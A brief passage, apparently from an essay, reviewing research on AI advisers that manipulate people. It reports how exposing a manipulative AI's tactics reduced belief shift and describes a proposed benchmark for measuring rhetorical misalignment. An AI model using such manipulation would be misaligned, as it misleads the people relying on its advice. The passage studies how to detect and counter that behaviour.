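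Warnings can work better if they identify what the adviser is doing. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people moved 15.3 points towards a manipulative AI's goal when they had no warning, but only 3.3 points when they saw its tactics exposed during the conversation. The general warning and "Sponsored" labels in the e-book experiment had a much smaller effect.

People may reject sound advice along with manipulation, so a smaller shift in belief isn't always an improvement. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) proposes comparing people's decisions with those a perfectly rational listener would make after receiving the same information in the same words. This benchmark is more useful because it would show how much a committee lost by misreading its adviser.
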